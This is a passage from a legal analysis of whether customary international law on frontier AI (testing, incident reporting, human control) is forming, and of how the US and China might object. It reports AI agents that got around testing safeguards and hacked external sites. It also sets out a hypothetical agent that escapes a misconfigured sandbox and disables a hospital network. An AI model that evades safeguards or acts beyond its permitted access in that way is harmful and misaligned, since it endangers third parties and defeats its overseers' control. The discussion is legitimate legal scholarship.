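| Reporting of serious incidents | The EU, California, New York and Illinois; China for cybersecurity | Both, in part | "Value" recognised, cooperation still to explore | A duty to tell other governments |
| Human control of frontier models | No state in general terms | Neither | "Must", but with no defined conduct | A definition, and practice that fits it |

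None of the five norms is yet a customary rule. All five lack *opinio juris*, because no government states in these texts that international law already obliges it to test models, publish frameworks or report incidents.

### What company commitments can contribute

Company conduct is not state practice, so the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in Paris are not evidence of the position of the United States, which did not sign. Natorski finds that governments make the decisive choices in AI diplomacy even when companies take part.

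Commitments can still help a customary rule form, because companies work out what the rule might say and show that it is affordable. CSIS found that American bills that mirrored what developers already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Once a legislature turns a promise into a legal duty, the duty counts as state practice, even though industry wrote the first version. California's law developed in roughly this way from the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks.

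Industry support also removes one of the usual reasons for governments to object. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan in July 2026 that included independent testing. Two months later, according to Aguirre, Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But the July plans all favoured a body led by the United States, which other governments might find hard to accept. And if an American institution tested American models, that would not show that the United States had a legal obligation to other countries to test them.

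A commitment can also count against a rule if a government endorses it as not legally binding. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. According to Görgen's (2026) critical commentary, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Trump's signature makes the document relevant as a statement by the United States. The wording "morally binding" suggests that neither the companies nor the president meant to accept a legal duty.

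Companies are also free to let their promises lapse. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments in which Anthropic scored a B-minus and other leading developers a C or worse. In a separate 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Poor compliance by companies makes it harder to argue that a general practice exists for governments to adopt as law, though it does not break a customary rule.

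### Whether custom could form quickly

Customary law needs no fixed length of time to form, and the usual example of a rule that formed quickly is the freedom to use outer space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. That satellite and later ones passed over dozens of countries, and no government complained that they had violated its airspace. In 1963 the General Assembly declared unanimously that all states were free to use outer space. The lawyer Bin Cheng soon wrote of "instant" custom. The International Law Commission has rejected that label, but the rule still took only six years to form.

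Frontier AI has some of the same features. Two states dominate it, as two dominated spaceflight, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the practice that matters. Domestic laws are already becoming similar in outline. Every country also has a forum in which it could state its legal view. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 members in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

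A serious AI accident could make customary law form even faster. After the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union, which had been slow to tell its neighbours, signed it. The convention was a treaty rather than custom, but it shows how quickly states can accept a duty to report after a failure to report has caused visible harm.

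The same example also supports an argument against fast custom. Freedom to use space, like the American claim to the continental shelf, was a right that other states lost little by accepting. Testing and reporting duties, by contrast, cost money, may reveal secrets and could slow a country's developers while a rival's carry on. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and Brookings describes the gap between the United States and China as widening. Governments also have good reasons to keep the results of dangerous-capability tests secret, and secret practice does not help create customary law.

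Participation is uneven too. Natorski notes that only a few states consistently take part in the main AI governance discussions, and CSIS found voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent" from frontier rulemaking. Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone have since signed one of the 2026 texts, which helps, but signing a declaration is much weaker evidence of custom than passing a law or lodging a protest. Thresholds based on computing power may also go out of date before many countries adopt them, and a practice that keeps changing is hard to call uniform.

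The second argument is stronger for now. A customary duty to test frontier models, or to keep them under human control, is unlikely to form within a few years unless the United States and China both support it. A duty to warn other governments of a serious incident could form sooner, most likely after an accident whose effects cross a border.

The clearest sign of such a rule would be a legal protest over an untested release or a hidden incident. Judge Petrén found protests of this kind mostly missing in the French nuclear case. The leaders who signed the September call had an obvious occasion to protest, since they wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. But they cited these events as a reason for new measures and did not accuse any state of breaching an existing duty.

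## Do the United States and China qualify as persistent objectors on AI?

Neither country qualifies today. Since 2025 the United States has objected often and publicly to international bodies that might govern AI, but not to a duty to test models, report accidents or keep AI under human control. China has barely objected to anything. Both could still become persistent objectors, because no such duty has formed yet.

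### What the United States has rejected

The American objections began at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and the United States did not sign the declaration. Vance also said that the world needed international regulatory regimes that encourage AI rather than strangle it, so he was asking for lighter rules, not for none. The United Kingdom also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason, as its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. Britain's complaint that the text was too vague was not an objection to a rule, and it signed the Paris text of November 2026.

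The American position broadened that autumn. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The United States first voted against a UN measure on civilian AI on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts publish a yearly report on what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they cannot make rules. The Secretary-General had chosen the members, and the United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment. The vote was 117 in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay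 against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it distrusted the Russian expert on the list.

The American delegate registered a "strong objection to the establishment of the [Panel] as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence (Newsday, 2026). She complained that the selection of the experts had not been transparent, and offered American support for "like-minded nations" working together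 on AI. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia.

About a week later, Kratsios repeated at the AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States was nevertheless among the more than eighty countries, including China, that endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI.

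Trump put the objection most strongly on 22 September 2026, when he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, but also called the technology amazing and said "we have to be careful". Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Trump's objection to a scheme of control did not address this request for information.

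### What the United States has accepted

Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and drafted the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI. Biden also issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

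The Trump administration did not give up testing. Besides the federal agency's agreements with developers, the order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the framework concentrates on cybersecurity and "pointedly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance", but still counts the order as evidence that the major powers agree on testing before release. Legally, that reads too much into the order, because an order that rejects compulsion is some evidence against a duty to test. The order is not an objection to such a duty either, because it sets policy for American companies and does not address what the United States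 owes other countries.

The Trump administration claims power over AI developers. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) describes a social media post in which Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" but said his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. She also reports that the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The government is thus willing to control releases, as long as it makes the decision itself.

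The United States also let one UN measure pass and later attacked it. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the European Union's speaker welcomed a consensus on the AI text at the 2025 meeting that created the scientific panel. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote there on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. She could have done the same to the AI text, but the United States did not vote against the panel until six months later, when the remaining decision was who would sit on it.

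### The talks with China

Washington's dealings with Beijing are the clearest evidence that it accepts some international commitments on AI. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president.

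Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP article. Bessent was to lead the American side at talks in September, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* calls the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

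Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September, within four days of Trump's speech at the UN. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither text lists the incidents a government should report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what notice each side would give.

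When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. Trump had not softened his wider position, warning at the same summit that regulation could hamper innovation.

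These understandings are too vague to show that either government accepts a legal duty. A state can have a channel for sending warnings without being required to use it. The understandings also don't contradict what the United States told the UN, because it objected to international bodies, not to dealing directly with other governments. But in a future objection, the United States would find it hard to argue that telling a rival about AI accidents is unacceptable in principle, because it has agreed to build a channel for doing so.

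### China's record

China has supported most of the UN's work on AI. It co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, voted for the scientific panel and took part in the Geneva Dialogue. Before the February vote, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly. China's own delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

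In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea at a Pacific summit that autumn. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits and coordinate rules, so the proposal does not mean that China would accept inspections or binding limits. It still makes it difficult for China to adopt the American argument that international bodies should have no role in AI.

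Human control is the most consistent theme in China's statements. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked for a risk-based testing system and asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used similar language at the White House on 24 September 2026, as the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) indicates, and again in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

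But China did not join the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the September 2026 call or the Paris text of November. When the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development that September, Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. None of this amounts to a legal objection. A government can decline to sign a text because it dislikes the sponsors, the wording or the forum, and China gave no sign that it was rejecting a rule. The International Court of Justice gave more weight to Peru's failure to ratify two treaties in the *Asylum* case, but the custom at issue there was regional.

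### Applying the conditions

Under Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission, a state must object to a rule while it is forming, and no government has yet told the United States or China that custom obliges it to test a model or report an accident. An early objection could still be useful. The nuclear powers objected to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but they had a finished text to object to. When Kratsios rejected "global governance" in 2025, he could not know whether a later rule would cover testing, reporting or something else. Other states could therefore argue that the United States never objected to the rule that eventually formed.

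The objection must also be clear. The United States has not denied in any of these statements that international law requires, or may come to require, a particular safety measure, though it made that kind of denial about the 2017 treaty. Its objection to the scientific panel was narrower still, because "as currently constituted" could mean that it would have accepted a panel with other members.

The best American reply is that a government that rejects any international scheme to control AI must also reject an international duty to test it. The Commission does not require an objection to use any particular wording. In the *Fisheries* case, the Court inferred Norway's opposition from its conduct over many decades, without requiring a declaration about customary law.

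Two points weaken this reply. Norway drew lines longer than ten miles, so its conduct was incompatible with the rule Britain asserted. The United States tests frontier models and has agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, which is compatible with a duty to do both. A state could also comply with a customary duty by testing its own models under its own laws, without ceding authority to the UN or anyone else. Rejecting a "globalist scheme" therefore does not clearly reject such a duty.

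The same confusion weakened the American position on seabed mining. Opponents argue that the United States objected to the mining regime but never to the common heritage principle. On AI, comparing each government's record with four possible duties shows the difference.

| Possible customary duty | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an international body's authority over frontier AI | Has rejected it clearly and repeatedly since 2025 | Has not objected, and proposes a body of its own |
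| Test models before release | Runs voluntary tests, and has not denied a duty to other states | Requires assessments at home, and has not denied a duty to other states |
| Warn other governments of serious incidents | Agreed to a channel with China, and has not denied a duty | Agreed to the same channel, and has not denied a duty |
| Keep AI under human control | Agreed to it for military decisions, by Bessent's account | Has called for it since 2023 |

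The United States would probably qualify as a persistent objector to the first duty if that duty became custom, provided that the country kept objecting. American diplomats have put most of their effort into resisting this duty, although it is the least likely of the four to become custom. Custom rarely gives an organisation power over states that have not joined it, as the United States argues about the International Seabed Authority.

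In international law the objector is the state, so a new president inherits both the objections and the concessions of earlier ones. Biden's support for the Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 resolution is therefore part of the American record, but neither text stated a legal duty, so Trump's officials could object to one later without contradicting that record. The greater risk is that a president who took office in January 2029 could sign a text accepting such a duty, which alone might end an exemption. China has had the same leader since 2012, so its position has been steadier.

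A statement can also weaken a state's claim to be a persistent objector even if it does little to prove the rule. Xi's calls for human control are poor evidence of *opinio juris* because they describe what governments ought to do, without referring to an existing obligation. But if a customary duty of human control formed, China could hardly claim that it had clearly refused it. The American signature in New Delhi does less to weaken the US position, since a call for secure and trustworthy AI is too general to contradict an objection to any particular measure.

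### Wording an objection to incident reporting

Suppose that the United States wanted to stay outside a duty to report serious AI incidents to other governments, the candidate that seems likeliest to become custom. An adequate objection could be short:

> The United States does not accept that customary international law requires, or is coming to require, any state to report AI incidents to other states or to an international organisation. If such a rule forms, the United States will not be bound by it. If the United States shares information about AI incidents, including through its channel with China, it does so by choice and not from a sense of legal obligation. Its votes, negotiations and agreements on this subject do not change this position.

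The first sentence identifies the conduct and the source of law, which the speeches of 2025 and 2026 never did, and is meant to prevent the rule from forming. The second claims an exemption if the rule forms anyway. The third lets the United States keep exchanging warnings without creating evidence that it accepts the rule. The last keeps its participation in conferences from being treated as acceptance, though no general disclaimer can cancel a later statement that plainly accepts the duty.

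The State Department could send this text to the UN Secretary-General, ask for its circulation to all members, and repeat it at the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A court would find it harder to treat a social media post as a considered legal position, even though the post would also be public. The statement would also need a term for the technology that other governments recognise, because "super intelligence" might leave doubt about which systems the statement covered.

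Some later acts would weaken or end the objection, while others would leave it intact.

| Later American act | Likely effect on the objection |
|---|---|
| Warning China of an incident through the channel | None, because the statement describes such warnings as voluntary |
| A federal law making companies report to an American agency | None, unless the government says that international law requires it |
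| Voting for a resolution that "encourages" states to share reports | Little |
| Voting, without explanation, for a resolution that "recalls the obligation" to report | Serious, and possibly fatal |
| Joining a treaty that requires reporting | A treaty duty while membership lasts; the exemption from custom survives if the United States restates it |
| Years of silence while other states assert the duty | Uncertain, since Washington and the Commission differ on how often a state must repeat itself |
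| Accusing another state of breaking customary law by hiding an incident | Probably fatal |

If a Chinese model caused an accident and Beijing concealed it, American officials would be under great pressure to call the concealment illegal. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China of failing to report the Covid-19 outbreak promptly to the World Health Organization, as a health treaty required. A similar accusation about AI, with no treaty behind it, would rest on the custom that the United States had rejected. American officials could still call the concealment reckless, or a breach of whatever the two governments had agreed about the channel, without giving up their country's objection to the custom.

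China could object to a norm on incident reporting in almost the same words, since it has never endorsed a duty to report to other governments. To object to a norm on human control, it would first have to explain why its leaders have been calling for human control since 2023.

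## The existing duty to prevent harm to other states

A state cannot release itself by a statement from custom that already binds it, though a statement might keep the United States outside a future duty to report AI incidents. One existing rule forbids a state to let anyone use its territory to cause significant harm to other states. It is a due diligence duty, so a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none occurs. If the rule extends to frontier AI, the United States and China already owe other countries some care over what their developers build and test, whatever they say about new norms.

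### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

The rule began with a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, which released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the claimant established the injury by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter's future emissions.

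The International Court of Justice stated a broader version of this duty, not limited to pollution, in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than forty sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The Court wrote that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

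In *Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by not informing the river's joint commission first, but that Argentina had not proved that the working mill caused harmful pollution. It added that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. A state can therefore break the law by skipping a procedure, even if nobody proves damage. In 2015, for example, the Court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the impact of a road along the Nicaraguan border before building it, although Nicaragua had not shown that the road caused significant harm.

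These cases contain two versions of the duty. Under *Corfu Channel*, a state must act once it knows that something on its territory endangers others. The environmental duty starts earlier, when a risk exists, and requires precautions. Only the environmental version would clearly require a government to have AI models examined before anyone is hurt.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, wanted the Court to leave the subject to the climate treaties. China's representative hoped the Court would uphold the UN negotiations as "a primary channel for global climate governance", according to TerraDaily. The United States (2024) argued in its written statement that the duty to prevent cross-border harm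 had never applied to anything like global emissions, and that if it did apply, complying with the climate treaties would be enough.

In its unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court held that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. Because it had already said in 1996 that states must respect the environment of areas beyond national control, it did not limit the duty of prevention to pollution crossing a single border. It held that the duty applies even when the harm comes from many states' combined emissions and each state's share is hard to identify. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the Court rejected some high emitters' argument that the climate treaties take precedence. Advisory opinions do not bind states,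 but they may serve as evidence of international law, as the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries’ Climate Obligations* explains.

According to the Court, due diligence requires a state to have laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private as well as public operators. The state must also seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, use readily available technology to reduce it, and assess risky projects in advance. Sometimes it must notify and consult other states. The standard rises with the probability and severity of the harm and with the state's resources, so it is higher for the United States than for a poor country.

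The Court also held that the standards for measuring diligence may come from "binding and non-binding norms". If the same reasoning applied to AI, a claimant could cite the September 2026 call for testing as evidence of what a careful government does, even though the call creates no obligation by itself. But the Court was referring to decisions by treaty conferences in which nearly every state takes part, and to recommended technical norms, so a text with twenty signatories would have much less authority.

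In the other passage, the Court wrote that states may not present their climate efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". The United States describes its AI testing in similar terms, but calling it voluntary would not be a defense to a claim under an existing duty.

The Court also held that custom binds states outside the climate treaties, which matters for any government that might refuse an AI treaty. A non-party that cooperates as fully as the parties do may count as meeting its customary duties, but one that does not cooperate has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. This reasoning depends on treaties that almost every state has joined, such as the Paris Agreement, which has 195 parties. AI has no comparable treaty, so a frontier AI power does not yet face that burden.

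The Court relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It agreed with an earlier ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But the Court called the climate standard "stringent" partly because the danger was "indisputably established" by a UN scientific panel whose reports the participants accepted as the best available science. The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is far more contested. The new UN scientific panel on AI might eventually play a similar role, though the United States, which voted against its membership, would probably dispute its reports.

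### Why an objection now would come too late

The United States won *Trail Smelter* as the claimant, so it can hardly say that it objected to the rule from the beginning. At the climate hearings, states generally agreed that custom requires them to prevent significant environmental harm, and disagreed mostly about whether the duty covered emissions. In its written statement, the United States acknowledged that the Court had identified a due diligence standard for cross-border environmental harm. A government that announced today that the duty did not bind it would be a subsequent objector, so its objection would have no effect.

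Leaving a treaty does not release a state from duties that also exist under customary law either. Inside Climate News' *A Landmark Court Ruling Looms Over U.S. Absence at COP30* reports that the State Department defended the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement by calling the agreement a "scam". Nikki Reisch, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, answered that withdrawing does not absolve the United States of its climate obligations. In *The International Court of Justice's Climate Opinion and What it Means*, Bookman (2025) considers the finding that these obligations also come from custom and human rights law a significant part of the opinion.

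A frontier AI power can still argue that the existing duty does not cover AI. The United States made the same argument about emissions and lost, but the argument is stronger for AI, because emissions at least harm the environment. If applying the duty to AI means creating a new rule, a state can object while that rule forms, but if it only means applying an old rule to new facts, it is too late to object.

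### The case for extending the duty to AI

The most ambitious argument is that international law already requires states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make this argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Existing laws mostly deal with narrower risks such as privacy and consumer safety. Because nobody knows the probability of extinction, they rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law that now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment. They argue that the right to life makes precaution a positive obligation, since governments must protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them.

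Basing the duty on a general principle would also make it harder for a state to escape the duty as a persistent objector. General principles and custom are separate sources of international law, and the International Law Commission's conclusion on persistent objectors deals only with custom.

The weak point is the status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. In a trade dispute over hormone-treated beef in the 1990s, the United States argued that precaution was only an "approach" and not customary law, and the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle the question. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making it custom. The 2025 climate opinion supports the more modest view that precaution helps determine how much care a state must take when it already has a duty to prevent harm,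 but it does not show that precaution creates such a duty.

The right to life is a firmer basis, but it mainly protects a state's own population. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a government's failure to protect people from killing by non-state actors, possibly including AI, can sometimes violate international law. The United States has ratified the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while China has only signed it. Both are bound by the customary right to life. The United States reads the covenant as protecting only people in its territory and under its jurisdiction. In the climate case, it also denied that the covenant required it to protect the climate system from emissions. A victim in Nairobi or Berlin would therefore have difficulty relying on the covenant against the United States.

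*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings are also relevant to the existing duty, because due diligence depends on what a government knew or should have known. At the climate hearings, states disagreed about when knowledge of the damage from emissions had triggered the duty (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024*, 2024). The heads of AI companies have described the dangers of AI in public, including at the Security Council, so a government would struggle to claim it was unaware of them in general, though it could still say that it had no reason to expect a particular accident.

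A narrower argument concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. The duty would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as governments, and it would apply whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. The article acknowledges, however, that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm.

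This is the most convincing version of the argument, because it does not depend on the precautionary principle or a theory of extinction. It also fits how international law has treated earlier inventions. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* notes that the law is neutral about technology, and cites the International Court of Justice's view that the rules on force apply to every kind of weapon. It also warns that governments could weaken existing standards if they compromised to reach an AI treaty.

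### Physical harm and the dispute over cyberspace

Nearly all the cases on preventing harm in advance concern rivers, air and land. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences". An AI agent that shut down a power station would meet that condition, but one that copied a company's files probably would not. Supporters of the wider duty can cite *Corfu Channel*, which is not about the environment, but that judgment required that the state know of the danger, and it did not mention testing or risk assessment.

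Governments have already argued about whether the duty applies online. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since treated due diligence online as a legal obligation, and the African Union and the European Union supported it in common positions in 2024. China's paper on sovereignty in cyberspace contains similar language but does not use the term "due diligence".

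New Zealand and Israel in 2020, and the United Kingdom in 2021, indicated that they did not think states had established a binding due diligence rule for cyberspace. The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation under international law. Its 2024 statement to the Court concerned environmental harm, so the two positions do not contradict each other.

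In the 2021 statement, unlike in its speeches on AI, the United States named the legal duty it rejected. That objection was in time if a cyber rule is still forming, but about seventy years late if *Corfu Channel* already covers everything that happens on a state's territory.

*Corfu Channel* probably covers the clearest cases. If a government must warn ships about mines, it presumably must also give warning of an attack on a foreign hospital that it knows is coming from its territory. Support for preventive duties online is much weaker. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, accepts a binding due diligence rule but records a majority view against a duty to monitor networks in advance. By the same reasoning, a government that learned of a dangerous AI agent would have to act, but custom would not clearly oblige it to test every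 agent beforehand.

### An agent that breaks into a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills in an environment it believes is sealed. A configuration mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet. It breaks into a German hospital group's network and disables its records for four days, and two patients die because doctors cannot see their test results.

*Two nodes of interaction* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, describes several AI incidents that came to light between July and September 2026. OpenAI agents compromised the AI tools company Hugging Face, hijacked a German website and hacked an Australian government site. Anthropic reported four incidents involving Claude models. The article also considers what would happen if a state used an AI model that interfered with another state's sovereignty without anyone intending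 it. The answer depends partly on whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent, and some states doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule at all.

In the hospital example a private company ran the agent, so Germany would claim that the United States had failed to take reasonable care, not that it had attacked Germany. Under the environmental version of the duty, the American government should have had enforceable rules for companies that test agents able to break into computers. Those rules would probably have required a risk assessment, a real barrier between the test and the internet, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent. The barrier is the easiest of these to demand, because it is ordinary technology. The government should also have warned other countries of the danger if they needed the information to protect themselves.

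*Corfu Channel* would have required less of the United States. Once it knew that the agent was inside the hospital's systems, it would have had to warn Germany and do what it reasonably could to stop the attack. The government would probably be liable if it received the company's report and did nothing, but probably not if the company kept the break-in secret and officials had no reason to suspect it.

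The United States would emphasise how much choice due diligence leaves to governments. In December 2024 it told the Court that the standard gives states "a wide margin of appreciation" and is ill-suited to general instructions issued in advance. The Court partly disagreed in 2025, holding that a general standard is possible where the character of the risk calls for one, and that courts should assess compliance objectively. But it did not require a particular law, and Germany could not win merely by showing that the EU has stricter rules.

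| What Germany would have to prove | Evidence it could use | Likely American reply |
|---|---|---|
| The duty covers computer break-ins | *Corfu Channel*; the positions of the EU and the African Union | The United States has denied a general due diligence duty since 2021 |
| The agent caused the failure | Hospital logs and the company's own records | Another intruder was in the network |
| The harm was significant | Two deaths and four days without records | Hard to contest, unlike a defaced website |
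| Washington knew or should have known of the risk | The incidents of 2026 and the developers' warnings | This agent behaved in a new way |
| Washington did not take reasonable measures | No binding federal rule on testing, though a barrier is cheap | Voluntary testing, state laws and criminal law were a reasonable system |

The United States would hold most of the evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court allowed a state that lacks direct proof to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, but it also held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there. Foreseeability has become easier to prove since the summer of 2026. A government could have called such an accident a surprise before the first reported break-ins, but that claim would be much less believable after the fifth.

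Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that lawyers have given much less attention to responsibility and compensation after cross-border AI harm than to preventing it. An older case suggests how a court might reason about compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no money because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had acted. By that reasoning, Germany would have to show not only that the United States had breached its duty but also that proper American rules would have prevented the deaths. That would be fairly easy to show if a required barrier would have kept the agent off the internet, and much harder if the agent had got through a barrier that everyone thought was sound.

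## What an exemption would be worth: foreign law, courts and markets

If a frontier AI power objected in time, kept objecting, and won an exemption from a customary duty to test models or report accidents, other governments could no longer accuse it of breaking that rule or claim compensation for a breach. They would also lose the right to take countermeasures over that duty. Countermeasures are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that international law allows only in response to another state's breach. Other governments could still do anything they were already free to do, including deciding what companies may sell on their territory. The exemption's value also depends on whether anyone could have enforced the duty.

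### Who could sue

No state has to answer a claim in the International Court of Justice unless it has consented. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains that a state can consent by agreeing with its opponent to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court, or by accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance. Compulsory jurisdiction applies only between states that have both accepted it. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) counts 75 states that have accepted it, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

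China's Nationalist government, which later lost the civil war, accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946. According to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, Beijing told the Secretary-General in December 1972 that it did not recognise that acceptance. Beijing has not made a declaration of its own.

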